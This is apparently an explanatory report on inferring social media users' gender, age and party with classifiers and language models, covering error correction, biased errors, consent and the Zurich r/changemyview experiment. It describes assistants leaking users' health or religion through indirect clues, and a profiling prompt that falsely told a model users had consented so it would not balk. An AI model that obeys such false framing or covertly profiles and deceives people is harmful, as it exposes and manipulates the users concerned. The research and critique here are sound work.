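The labeller can also read the posts the model cites for 200 of its labels and mark whether each label rests on a disclosure, a deduction or a stereotype. Deleting the disclosures and running the model again would show how much its accuracy depended on them. If most of the remaining labels rest on stereotypes, the results may still describe a large group reasonably well, provided the errors roughly cancel out, but the labeller should not attach those labels to individual users.

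### Clues in messages that assistants write

Some people now let AI assistants write for them, and an assistant can add clues that its user would have left out. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with five current models and ten invented users. Each assistant had a memory of its user's life, including records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, Judaism or financial distress. It had to answer a routine message, such as one about a hotel booking. A separate model read the reply and made up to three guesses about the writer. *InferPriv* scored only cases in which the reply did not need to reflect the attribute.

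Under an instruction not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases. The separate model still guessed it in 25%, 16% and 16%, respectively. These figures subtract how often it guessed the attribute when the assistant had no such records. The replies contained clues such as a request for a low-sodium meal or a need to be back before sundown on Friday. Telling GPT-6.1 Sol to reason longer did not reduce the problem.

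Huang and colleagues counted a leak if any one of five replies gave the attribute away, so the rates overstate how often a single reply does so. They also didn't test forum posts or inferences about party. But one attribute can reveal others. A reply that asks for pasteurized food and non-alcoholic drinks suggests that the writer is pregnant, which also indicates her sex and approximate age.

Removing the condition's name from the assistant's memory hardly reduced how often the separate model guessed it. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the separate model's first guess was right in 21.0% of cases when most records named the condition and in 20.6% when none did. If a record lists insulin and a glucose monitor, the assistant can still plan around diabetes, and its plans can then reveal the condition.

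## Measuring the errors and who bears them

Every method of labelling users makes mistakes, and how much they matter depends on what the labels are for. Suppose a forum has 1,000 users, of whom 300 are women and 700 are men. A classifier with a true positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.25 would label them like this:

| | Labelled women | Labelled men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 225 | 75 | 300 |
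| Men | 175 | 525 | 700 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Classification means giving each user a label, and the classifier does this poorly. Of the 400 users it labels as women, 175 (44%) are men. Quantification means estimating what share of the group are women. Counting the labels gives 40% when the true share is 30%, but a researcher who knows the classifier's error rates can recover the true share.

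### Correcting a group estimate

The users labelled as women are the women the classifier finds plus the men it mislabels. If p is the true share of women, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

observed share = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example this is (0.40 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30, which is the true share. But 250 of the 1,000 labels are still wrong, and the calculation does not identify them.

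Researchers can also add up probabilities instead of counting labels. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) uses the name Leslie as an example. If 77% of people called Leslie are women, a tool that picks the more likely gender for each person will count 100 women among 100 Leslies. Adding up the probabilities gives 77.

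The correction works only if the error rates are right for the forum being studied. If the classifier mislabels 30% of this forum's men rather than 25%, it will label 435 users as women, and the formula will give 37%. Dividing by 0.50 doubles any error in the numerator. A weaker classifier, with rates of 0.60 and 0.40, would multiply it by five. If the classifier labelled only 20% of a large forum's users as women, the formula would give an impossible −10%, a sign that the error rates don't apply there.

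A researcher could measure the error rates by asking 200 randomly chosen users for their gender. Even if everyone answered, the corrected share of women would have a margin of error of about 11 points, because the 200 would include only about 60 women from whom to estimate the true positive rate. Counting the women among the 200 would give a margin of about 6 points, so for a single forum the researcher might as well skip the classifier. The correction is more useful when one set of error rates applies to many forums, but that is also when it is hardest to be sure the rates are right for each forum.

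### How large the errors are on Reddit

Cinus and colleagues tested this kind of correction on groups of Reddit users who had declared their birth year, gender or party. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and true shares, in percentage points.

| Method | Birth year | Gender | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, corrected | 14 | 11 | 18 |
| Waller and Anderson's method, corrected | 19 | 33 | 21 |
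| Waller and Anderson's method, uncorrected | 20 | 48 | 26 |

The correction improved Waller and Anderson's method for gender, but not enough to make it reliable. The formula divides by the difference between a method's true and false positive rates, which is close to zero when the method gives almost everyone the same label.

The Naive Bayes errors, which Cinus and colleagues describe as low, are large enough to limit what the estimates can show. With an average error of 11 points, researchers can tell a forum where 80% of users are women from one where 30% are, but they can't show that a forum's share of women rose from 30% to 35%. Comparing two forums is harder because each estimate has its own error. If those errors are independent, the estimated difference will be off by about 16 points on average. For party, an 18-point error could make a forum that is 60% Republican look 42% Republican.

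The test groups were also unusually easy to guess, because their makeup was close to that of the whole dataset, in which 49% of users were women. A guess of 49% every time would probably have been off by less than 11 points. That guess would fail badly in a forum that is 90% male, where Naive Bayes might do much better. But the tests didn't include such lopsided groups, so the accuracy of Naive Bayes on them is unknown.

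Cinus and colleagues also propose calculating a margin of error from the classifier's calibrated probabilities. For 1,000 users, this margin is at most about 3 percentage points either way. It covers only chance variation and assumes the probabilities are right for the group, so reporting it alone would make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

### What wrong labels do to comparisons

Researchers often want to compare women and men, not just count them. Suppose moderators have deleted a comment by 20% of the forum's women and 10% of its men. Women make up 56.25% of the users labelled women and 12.5% of those labelled men. The expected deletion rates in the labelled groups are therefore

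- labelled women: 0.5625 × 20% + 0.4375 × 10% = 15.63%
- labelled men: 0.125 × 20% + 0.875 × 10% = 11.25%

An auditor who took the labels at face value would measure a difference of 4.375 points instead of the true 10, and in a small forum might dismiss it as chance. The two labelled groups differ by only 43.75 points in their share of women, so dividing 4.375 by 0.4375 recovers the true difference.

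Researchers seldom make such a correction. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reviewed communication scholars' use of automated classifiers and found that they largely ignore the problem. According to *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (2026), earlier work in economics showed that even classifiers with error rates below 1% can substantially bias later estimates. This can happen when a group is rare. If 100 of 10,000 users belong to a group and the classifier is wrong about 1% of members and 1% of everyone else, it will correctly label 99 members and wrongly label 99 other people as members. Half of the people labelled as members are then not members, and any measured difference between the group and other users shrinks by about half.

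Both the shrinkage and its correction depend on the errors being unrelated to the outcome. In the example, this means that moderators delete comments by the 75 women the classifier misses as often as comments by the 225 it finds, and that they likewise treat correctly and incorrectly classified men the same. That assumption fails if the moderators react to the same cues as the classifier.

Suppose they delete a comment from 20% of the users whose writing the classifier labels as feminine and from 10% of the rest, whatever their gender. The true rates are then 17.5% for women and 12.5% for men, a difference of 5 points. The labelled groups differ by 10 points, so the labels now exaggerate the disparity. Applying the correction would increase the error, raising the estimated difference to about 23 points.

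To find out which situation applies, the researcher needs both the true gender and the outcome for some users in the study. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* tested several statistical corrections that use such a sample, and concluded that even classifiers with systematic errors can be useful if researchers design the study carefully. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* points out that large samples of this kind are often unavailable. They are especially hard to get for pseudonymous users, because the researcher has to ask people who chose not to disclose their gender.

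### Why error rates may not carry over

Most researchers measure error rates on people who have declared an attribute, then apply the classifier to people who haven't. A woman asking for relationship advice has a reason to mention her gender that a woman discussing football does not, so a classifier trained and tested on women who declare their gender may miss many who don't. Cinus and colleagues found that the users in their declared data were active in a narrower range of communities, and that declarations of party were typical of political forums such as r/politics and r/news.

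Suppose the classifier correctly labels 75% of women who declare their gender but only 60% of those who don't, and mislabels 25% of men in both groups. In a forum of 300 women and 700 men, none of whom have declared their gender, it will label 180 women and 175 men as women. A researcher who corrects this total of 355 using the error rates measured on declarers will estimate that 21% of users are women, when the true figure is 30%, and nothing in the calculation will reveal the mistake.

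Users who are easy to label also behave differently from other users. In *How Does Twitter User Behavior Vary Across Demographic Groups?*, Wood-Doughty, Smith and colleagues (2017) applied four gender classifiers to a sample of a million Twitter users. All four agreed on only 2% of them. Of that 2%, 18.6% had attached a location to at least one tweet, compared with 7.9% of the whole sample, and 86% had accounts older than the median. A researcher who kept only these users would overestimate how many Twitter users share their location. Wood-Doughty and colleagues didn't know the users' true genders, so they couldn't check whether the labels were correct.

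A method's accuracy can also change between platforms. Lee and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, infer party from a single text on two sites. Its macro F1 was 0.62 on Debate.org but 0.53 on Reddit, hardly better than guessing. Debate.org users write arguments, while most Reddit comments are very short. Cohen and Ruths reported that the choice of test users had inflated published accuracy for party on Twitter by nearly 30%.

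Even where each cue means the same thing, the mix of people may differ from one group to another. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of the American Sociological Association, where women make up 56% of members, but 83% of the section on sex and gender and 33% of the section on mathematical sociology. Someone named Leslie is more likely to be a woman in the first section than in the second. A tool that assigns the same probability in both will probably undercount women in the first and overcount them in the second.

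### Whom the errors affect

In the forum of 1,000, the classifier is wrong about 25% of women and 25% of men. Equal error rates can make a classifier look fair while hiding large differences within each group. Suppose 200 of the 300 women write mostly about subjects the classifier associates with women, and the other 100 write mostly about football and programming. The classifier could correctly identify 180 of the first group (90%) and 45 of the second (45%) and still have a true positive rate of 75%. A study of how programmers treat women would then miss most of the women it was meant to study.

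Lockhart and colleagues found differences this large in labels based on names. They emailed a survey to social scientists who had published in academic journals, and 19,924 people, about 14% of those contacted, took part. They then compared the gender each person reported with the gender four popular tools inferred from the person's name. The most popular tool, genderize.io, was wrong 4.6% of the time overall, but the rate varied widely:

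| Group | Share given the wrong gender |
|---|---|
| Everyone the tool labelled | 4.6% |
| Chinese men | 13% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Transgender people | 57% |
| Non-binary people | 100% |

The tool mislabelled women 3.5 times as often as men. It mislabelled every non-binary person because it offers only two genders. This also explains most of its errors about transgender people, since 92% of the transgender people it mislabelled were non-binary. Its error rate for transgender men was 8%.

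More data wouldn't fix the errors about Chinese women. The masculine name 张伟 and the feminine name 张薇 both become "Zhang, Wei" in English-language databases, which removes the information that distinguishes them before the tool processes the name. Lockhart and colleagues repeated their analysis using only labels to which the tools assigned at least 99% confidence, and large differences between groups remained.

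High confidence thresholds can create another bias. *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, which compared three commercial tools, found that keeping only confident labels reduced errors among the people who remained but excluded many others, especially people from Asian countries. If the gender gap in those countries differs from the gap elsewhere, excluding these people will shift a study's overall estimate.

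Labels based on posts can also be accurate on average but poor for some groups. In Zaman and Garimella's test on ChatGPT histories, for example, Llama 3.3 identified 89% of men but only 50% of women. If it labelled the other 11% of men as women, its labels would put the share of women at about 24% instead of the actual 34%.

Other tests of language models have found unequal errors, but not always against the same people:

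- For race, Claude identified nearly all the white authors in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, but only 22% of Hispanic authors and 17% of Black authors.
- For politics, *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* found that GPT-4o was significantly less accurate for conservatives than for liberals or moderates among 1,384 people who had answered a survey. It counted only people who called themselves "strongly conservative" as conservatives.
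- For gender, the same survey showed no notable difference between women and men with GPT-4o, while OpenAI's o3 was clearly better at recognizing men.
- For age, three of the six models in Lee's test attributed the 17-year-old's deliberately untypical exam answer to an adult in more than 80% of attempts.

Small tests can suggest biases that largely disappear in bigger ones. With 27 invented accounts, the GPT models in the web-browsing study inferred age and social class less accurately for women than for men. This difference largely vanished among the 1,384 real users. The initial difference may have been due to chance, or to a weakness that affects only accounts with few posts.

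There is less evidence about dialect. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) gave ten models texts with the same meaning in different varieties of English. Compared with standard American English, the models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative descriptions of the kind a landlord might apply to a tenant. The study measured the traits that models attribute to writers, not whether they infer a writer's age, gender or party correctly. Still, models whose associations vary this strongly with dialect could easily make different demographic errors about people who write in these varieties, and researchers who label such users should check for those errors.

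Errors in identifying a writer can also depend on the writer's demographic group. In *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, Wyss and Overdorf (2025) tested software that matches anonymous texts to a list of suspected authors. They found no bias by gender, age or native language when the true author was on the list, but when the true author was missing, the software tended to choose someone from the same demographic group. If an investigator's list omits the woman who wrote a post, another woman is therefore more likely to be wrongly blamed for it.

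Correcting a group estimate does not help the people who were mislabeled. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), which examines the use of names to infer demographics, considers harm to individuals as well as to groups. If a platform acts on each label, every error affects someone, such as an adult treated as a minor.

### When the labels produce the finding

Wrong labels can also create the stereotypes that a study appears to find. Suppose a researcher labels all users who have commented in a set of forums about skincare and relationships as women, and everyone else as men. In the forum of 1,000 users, 225 of the 300 women (75%) and 175 of the 700 men (25%) have commented there, so the error rates are the same as before. The researcher then reports that 100% of women and no men discuss skincare or relationships, a difference twice as large as the true one of 50 points.

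Few researchers would make the mistake so openly, but any trait correlated with the cues can introduce it. If people in those forums also write more emotionally, the people labelled as women will seem more emotional than women in general, and those labelled as men will seem less emotional than men in general. A language model that associates programming with men can produce the same kind of error even if no one chose a list of forums.

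Cinus and colleagues trained one version of Naive Bayes on such stereotypes, using opposing sets of communities instead of declarations. Its average error in counting was 11 points for gender, the same as with declared training labels. The error was 9 points for birth year, compared with 14 with declared labels, and 41 points for party, compared with 18. The stereotypes were therefore adequate for counting women or older users but nearly useless for counting Republicans. The researchers could find this out only because they had declarations to check against.

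Inferred labels can give accurate group totals and still misrepresent how the groups behave. Labels based on stereotypes are wrong for people who don't fit the stereotype, so a study that uses these labels counts atypical women as men.

This objection partly applies to Lee and colleagues' Reddit results on party, since people who earn upvotes in a partisan forum are likely to sound partisan elsewhere. Their results from Debate.org, where users stated their own party, are better evidence. The same topics tended to reveal party on both sites, so that finding probably doesn't depend on how they chose the Reddit users.

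*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* tests whether language models that recommend posts favour some groups of authors. It avoids errors of inference by using the demographics that 1,000 people reported in a survey, and warns that inferring the authors' demographics would be "noisy and potentially circular". The models strongly preferred posts about news and social issues, which made up 49% of posts by authors aged 65 or over but only 15% of posts by those under 25. Authors aged 65 or over were over-represented among the recommendations by 3.5 points. If the researchers had inferred age from the posts, a labeller that treated interest in the news as a sign of age would have marked more of the recommended authors as old and exaggerated this over-representation.

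If a survey isn't possible, researchers can keep the evidence for the label separate from the behaviour being studied. For example, a study of how women and men write could label users by the gender they declare in their posts, then remove those posts from the analysis. If the study has to use a classifier, researchers can retrain it without the cues closest to the outcome and check whether the finding holds. The finding should also appear among users who have declared their gender, although those users may not be typical.

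### What a paper should report

Readers can rarely tell from published papers how far to trust the labels. O'Connor and colleagues reviewed 74 studies that inferred the age or gender of Twitter users, and found that reported accuracy for gender ranged from 51% to 97%. They could not meaningfully compare the methods because the studies used different measures and test data. Of 24 studies that built their own labelled dataset, 11 had people judge users' gender from pictures, usernames or profiles, so their reported accuracy was partly agreement with those people's guesses. Only two provided working links to the whole dataset.

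A paper that relies on inferred labels should report the following:

- The number of users in each cell of a table like the one for the forum of 1,000. A single accuracy or F1 score doesn't let readers calculate the error rates or correct the results.

- Where the true labels came from, and how the test users differ from those in the study. The best check is a random sample of the study's own users. If that is impossible, the paper should say so and show how the result would change if the error rates were, for example, 10 points worse.

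- Error rates for each group the conclusions mention, including combinations such as older women, with the number of people behind each rate. If a group has only 12 test users, "too few to tell" is more honest than a percentage.

- How many users the researchers left unlabelled or excluded, the confidence threshold they used, and whether the result changes at a different one.

- The evidence the labels rest on, and whether any of it overlaps with the behaviour the study measures.

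- For a language model, the exact version, the date and the full prompt. In Lee's test, one added sentence about how writers adapt to their audience raised one model's accuracy by 21 points, while saying that the answers came from a college biology exam made the best model significantly worse.

- Both the raw and the corrected result. For the forum of 1,000, that means reporting that the classifier labelled 40% of users as women, that the corrected share is 30%, and which error rates produced the correction.

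Lockhart and colleagues recommend using name-based labels only for group totals, not as a variable for each person in a statistical model. In their survey, the tool misgendered people with disabilities more often than others, even among those who were not transgender. In a model that includes both inferred gender and disability, an effect of one could therefore appear to be an effect of the other. Researchers who still need individual labels should have true labels for enough of the same people to check for this error.

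## Consent and what users expect

People may object to being labelled without being asked, even if every label is correct and every error rate is reported. Researchers usually reply that the posts were already public. This argument is strong when researchers only read and count posts, but weaker when they infer things the users never posted.

### The case for treating posts as public

In the ethics statement of their Reddit study, Cinus and colleagues argue that their research "did not require informed consent". They reason that users knew anyone could read their posts, because the subreddits had no passwords and had thousands of active subscribers. Pseudonyms made it unlikely that anyone would discover who the users were, and the researchers also anonymized the usernames before the analysis and published only aggregate results.

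There are good reasons to let researchers study people's online comments without their consent. Nobody needs permission to count the cyclists who pass a window, and a historian can quote an old letter to a newspaper without tracing its writer. A researcher who reads old comments does nothing to the people who wrote them. Asking for consent can also skew the sample, since the people who reply are seldom typical of the rest. If every study needed everyone's consent, researchers could hardly check whether moderators treat women worse than men, while advertisers would continue to label users.

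Asking users for consent may also be impractical. To research *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, Reagle (2023) contacted Reddit users for interviews and found that the site allowed only one message every 40 seconds. At that rate, it would take about six months to write to the 403,428 users whose declared gender Cinus and colleagues collected. Writing to the members of a 1,000-person forum would take about 11 hours, so researchers who study small forums can't cite the limit as a reason not to ask.

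For *Estimating the household secondary attack rate and serial interval of COVID-19* (2024), two ethics committees at University College London agreed that the researchers could not feasibly obtain consent from so many Twitter users. For *Preparing for future pandemics* (2025), the researchers themselves decided that they needed neither consent nor a committee's approval, because tweets are public and they had no direct contact with the people who wrote them. The London procedure is better, because someone other than the researchers judged whether their reason for not obtaining consent was good enough.

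Parts of the ethics statement are out of date. Pseudonyms protect people less now that language models can link some accounts to real names, as Lermen and colleagues showed. Publishing only totals protects users from readers of the study, but Cinus and colleagues also released their trained models, which anyone can use to label individuals. They judged, without consulting the users, that the benefits outweigh the risk of misuse.

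### What a user agrees to by posting

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why a public post can still raise a privacy problem. It holds that a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting where the information was given. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) lists what those norms depend on, including the type of information, the social context, the recipient and the terms on which the information is passed on. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer.

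When a labeller infers copper_kettle's party, all four of these change:

| | The user's comments | The inferred label |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Sunscreen, a stiff knee, a truck, concert tickets | "Democrat" |
| Context | Several hobby and advice forums | A dataset about politics |
| Recipient | People reading each forum | The labeller and anyone who obtains the file |
| Terms | Offered in return for advice or conversation | Taken without the user's knowledge |

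Agreeing to publish each comment isn't the same as agreeing to a conclusion drawn from hundreds of them. Suppose a user is equally likely to be a Democrat or a Republican, and each of ten comments contains an independent clue that makes "Democrat" 1.3 times as likely relative to "Republican". One clue raises the probability that the user is a Democrat from 50% to 57%, which few people would worry about, but all ten raise it to 93%. A user who considered each comment separately could reasonably decide that it reveals nothing, yet someone who read all ten could infer the user's party fairly reliably.

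The labeller combines every forum the user has visited, writes the result down and can pass it on. A defender of public data can answer that people draw conclusions about each other all the time. Nobody would call it a violation if a regular in r/SkincareAddiction assumed that copper_kettle was a woman, but that impression comes from one forum and is usually soon forgotten. Under contextual integrity, it is therefore easier to justify estimating the share of women in r/SkincareAddiction than recording the party of each person who asks about sunscreen there.

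A weakness of the theory is that online norms are unsettled and can erode. If everyone came to expect software to profile them, profiling might count as normal. *Privacy in Public?* (2023) points out that others can always reinterpret a post in a later context, so users have little control over how people see them, yet they post as if they had it. A labeller who relies on that mistake is not respecting a choice the users made.

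### Whether declarations are "consented data"

Cinus and colleagues describe the self-declarations they collected as "consented data". A woman who begins a request for advice with "I (27F)" has chosen to tell the forum her age and gender, and recording what she stated is more respectful than guessing. But consent to research normally means that a person knows what the study is, agrees to take part and can withdraw. She had never heard of this study, and deleting her comment would not remove its influence from a trained model. In their ethics statement, the researchers also explain why they did not need consent, which suggests that they did not obtain it.

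The declarations also train a classifier that labels other people. Even if all 403,428 users had signed a consent form, they could not have consented for the millions of Reddit users who never stated a gender. "Self-disclosed data" would be an accurate term, and it is close to what Cinus and colleagues mean by "authenticity", which is using only demographic data that users disclosed themselves.

### What users and researchers think

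The best-known survey on this question is *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (Fiesler and Proferes, 2018). Fiesler and Proferes recruited Twitter users in July 2016 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, and analysed the answers of 268 people with public accounts. About 61% had not known that researchers use tweets, and about 65% thought researchers should not be able to do so without permission.

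Their discomfort depended heavily on how a researcher would use the tweets. The remaining respondents in each row were neutral.

| What the researcher does | Uncomfortable | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses one of your tweets among millions | 21% | 53% |
| Uses one of your tweets | 27% | 49% |
| Analyses one of your tweets among a few dozen | 47% | 29% |
| Uses your entire Twitter history | 49% | 33% |
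| Also analyses your profile, such as location and username | 55% | 24% |
| Uses a tweet you had later deleted | 64% | 16% |
| Never informs you | 67% | 17% |

Demographic labelling often uses a user's whole history and usually happens without their knowledge, so it is closer to the cases in the lower half of the table than to those in the top half. But Fiesler and Proferes did not ask about inferred labels, and people who do paid tasks online may be unusually relaxed about research.

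Some of the survey's results also support those who defend research on public data. Asked whether they would let a university researcher use a tweet, 53% of respondents said yes, 33% said it would depend and only 14% said no. Many of those who wanted researchers to ask would therefore have agreed. About 80% wanted to know if a researcher used their tweet, and 83% wanted to read the resulting article. Respondents seem to have cared more about being asked and told than about keeping researchers away.

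Researchers seldom ask users for consent. *Ethical and Methodological Considerations of Twitter Data for Public Health Research* (Takats, Kwan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 367 studies published up to October 2019. Only 119 reported approval from an ethics committee, including 68 that were granted an exemption, though some of the others may have had a review and not mentioned it. None of the studies that used only Twitter data sought consent, although 62 of the 367 quoted tweets directly or included other identifying information. Most of the studies analysed tweets rather than accounts, so the review describes public health research on Twitter in general more than the practice of labelling users.

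Deletions are one sign of what Reddit users expect. Reagle checked submissions from March 2022 and found that users had deleted 48% of those in three popular advice forums, including r/AmITheAsshole. The figure was 32% in forums on sensitive subjects such as depression and addiction, and 20% in technology forums. In the advice forums, most deletions happened within a week. A researcher who collects posts as they appear will therefore collect many that users meant to be temporary, and anyone who later shares the data may be sharing posts that users have since deleted.

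Reagle then interviewed 30 people who had deleted posts. Ten mentioned a fear of exposure or didn't want the post on their profile, and nine already had the answer they wanted. Most were not worried that copies might survive elsewhere, as long as nobody could easily connect the copies to their identity or other activity. One thought that only someone with "a serious stalker mentality" would bother to find the deleted posts. But a labeller builds a profile by connecting a person's posts, and software makes this easy. One early respondent asked whether Reagle was "stalking" people's message histories. The interviews probably understate the concern, since only about 7% of the people Reagle contacted responded.

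### How people react to seeing inferences

Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that drew conclusions about people from their own ChatGPT histories, and asked 18 regular users to rate 215 of these conclusions. Each participant chose about half of the ones they rated, and the tool added others that it classified as especially sensitive.

The participants felt more curiosity than distress. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average comfort was 4.0, and one compared the tool to a journal. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 1.7 for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.2 for those that were intrusive but expected. One participant didn't dispute the system's inference that she might be socially isolated, but she hadn't realized that anyone could work it out from her earlier conversations.

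Participants were uncomfortable with 15 inferences that they rated accurate, as well as 22 that they rated inaccurate. One participant considered an accurate inference about legal records related to gender identity a violation, "especially in the current political climate". A better classifier would reduce discomfort with inaccurate inferences but might increase discomfort with accurate ones.

Participants' comfort depended most on who used the inference. It averaged 3.8 when the chatbot's provider used it to improve conversations, 2.6 when advertisers used it and 2.3 when outside tools used it to act for the user. Participants explained that they had chosen to deal with the provider and got something in return. Forum users have not agreed to a similar exchange with a researcher who labels them, which suggests that their comfort might be closer to the lower figures. But people may trust a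 university more than an advertiser, and the study did not ask about researchers. Its participants were also few, knew a lot about AI and had volunteered to see what a system could infer about them.

### The University of Zurich experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI-powered accounts to comment on 1,061 of these posts without telling the posters, the forum's moderators or Reddit.

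The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three randomly assigned versions of the comments. In the generic version, language models were given only the post. In the personalized version, they were also given the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from their last 100 posts and comments. The third version came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies, ranked them in a knockout tournament and posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes.

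404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the profiling prompt, in which the researchers told the model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and that there was no need to worry about ethics or privacy. The users had not consented or agreed to donate anything. The researchers may have added the sentence to stop the model from refusing. In other ways the prompt followed good labelling practice, since it included "nonbinary" among the genders and allowed "unknown" for every attribute.

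The researchers had 478 posts left after discarding those that were later deleted. The personalized comments earned a delta in 18% of cases (95% confidence interval 13–25%), the generic ones in 17% (12–23%) and the third version in 9%, compared with 3% for human commenters. If the three groups were about the same size, the difference of roughly one percentage point between the personalized and generic comments has a margin of error of about eight points. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the inferred attributes made the comments more persuasive, although it was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

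Some of the AI accounts claimed to be rape survivors or Black opponents of the Black Lives Matter movement. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said it broke the forum's rules and Reddit's, and that the company was preparing formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts. The moderators, who had not known about the experiment in advance, withheld the researchers' names to protect their privacy.

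The researchers had said that the university's ethics committee approved the study. The university told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The university began an investigation and said the committee would review such studies more strictly in future and coordinate with online communities before experiments. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

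Much of the anger was about deception and invented identities, so the case is weaker evidence of how people feel about labelling alone. But it does expose a gap in the public-data argument, which would have excused the profiling because the posts were public and written under pseudonyms, and the researchers' summary reported results only as totals. The researchers then used the profiles to influence the same people. Whether a labeller needs consent has to depend on what the labels are for, as well as on where the posts came from.

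### What other people's messages reveal

Even if users could refuse to have their own posts analysed, they would not fully control what a labeller can infer. In *Writer Profiling Without the Writer's Text* (2017), Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky tried to infer Twitter users' attributes from the messages others sent them. Such messages can be revealing because people address a man as "bro" or a group of women as "ladies". The researchers trained one classifier on at least 100 incoming tweets per user and another on the users' own tweets.

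Incoming tweets identified gender correctly for 79.8% of users, compared with 75.2% for users' own tweets. Always guessing the more common gender would have given 52%. Users' own tweets were better only for age, with a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of about 4.1 years, compared with 5.4 for incoming tweets. Messages from about 20 people gave most of the benefit, and those from closer contacts revealed more about gender and age. Jurgens and colleagues did not try to infer party, but they could infer religion, which users may be just as keen to keep private.

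If the user copper_kettle deletes every comment, a reply that says "you and your husband should see a doctor about that knee" may remain. A labeller who honours a refusal should therefore leave out replies addressed to that user as well as the user's own posts. Jurgens and colleagues also simulated users who tried to hide by attracting messages from new people. A user with full knowledge of the classifier could reduce its accuracy on gender to about chance by adding 25% more contacts. But few users have that knowledge, and the simulation assumed that strangers would write to them as they had written to someone else.

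A useful classifier needs only about 1,000 labelled users, so the consent of a thousand volunteers could make it possible to label everyone else on the site, including people who would have refused. Asking each person is still the right way to decide whether to include their data, but it can't settle whether anyone should build the classifier, because the classifier affects the whole community.

### Notice, opt-out, consultation and debriefing

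When researchers can't ask everyone, they can still do more than nothing.

| Substitute | What it gives users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | A chance to object or delete posts | Many users never see it |
| Opt-out | A way to have their data removed | Treats silence as agreement |
| Community consultation | Influence over the study's design, or a veto | Moderators can't speak for every member |
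| Debriefing | An explanation afterwards and a chance to withdraw | Comes after the labelling |

Researchers are divided about asking users for consent. In *Researcher Views and Practices around Informing, Getting Consent, and Sharing Research Outputs*, Proferes and Walker surveyed 52 people who work with public Twitter data. If a tool could ask users for consent automatically, 16% of those who answered said they would use it, 59% said they might and 25% said they would not. For a tool that sent users the finished research, 66% said they would use it and only one person said they would not. The sample probably leans towards researchers who care about ethics.

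Some respondents feared that notice would make users anxious, or that people would behave differently if they knew someone was studying them. The second worry is hard to reconcile with the claim that users are already fully aware that their posts are public. Proferes and Walker argue that if users really know researchers may use their posts, a reminder should change little. A reminder could still influence people who know this but rarely think about it. Proferes and Walker found no systematic study of how much notice would change behavior on Twitter. Notice can't change posts that the researcher has already collected.

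A notice should say which attributes the researcher will infer, because users told only that "we study public posts" would not expect to be assigned a party. It should also explain how to object. At the request of a national review board, one of Proferes and Walker's respondents had to post a public explanation of the project and let users see and withdraw their data. In Fiesler and Proferes's survey, 29% said they would opt out of all academic research if they could, and another 25% said it would depend. If few users opt out of a real study, the most likely reason is that most of them never saw the notice.

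Consulting the community suits research on a single forum, where moderators know what members expect and can host a discussion. But moderators may have their own interests. They would be poor judges of whether to allow a study of their bias against women, for example, so the researcher should consult ordinary members too. For a classifier meant to cover all of Reddit, a survey of users from many forums would be a better guide than consulting any single community.

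Debriefing is most useful when advance notice would spoil an experiment, and software for doing it at scale has been in development since at least 2018. A message such as "we labelled you a Republican" could itself cause harm, especially if someone else reads it. It is safer to tell users which attributes the researcher inferred and let them ask to see or delete the result. The first message also needs care. After the early responses, Reagle rewrote the invitation to say that the researcher had not read the deleted posts and would not.

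Researchers can sometimes get real consent with little extra effort. A team studying doctors who had trained as advocates for reproductive healthcare was already sending them a survey. The team explained how it would use their Twitter activity and let them choose whether to give their usernames, according to Relias Media's *For Researchers Using Social Media Data, Consent Is Ethical Worry*. In the same article, the bioethicist Bonnie Kaplan says the terms people click through to join a platform are "far from informed consent".

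Whatever the law requires, how far researchers should go to inform users and get their consent depends on how they keep and use the labels. If a study only estimates the share of women in a large forum and keeps no individual labels, a reasonable minimum is a clear notice, an opt-out and an independent ethics review. Researchers need users' agreement to keep a lasting record of each user's party, because a leak could expose those users to retaliation. They also need agreement for any experiment that treats people differently according to their labels. The Zurich team could have recruited members of r/changemyview who agreed to receive some AI-written comments over the following months, and waited until the end to tell them which ones.

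## What the law and platform rules allow

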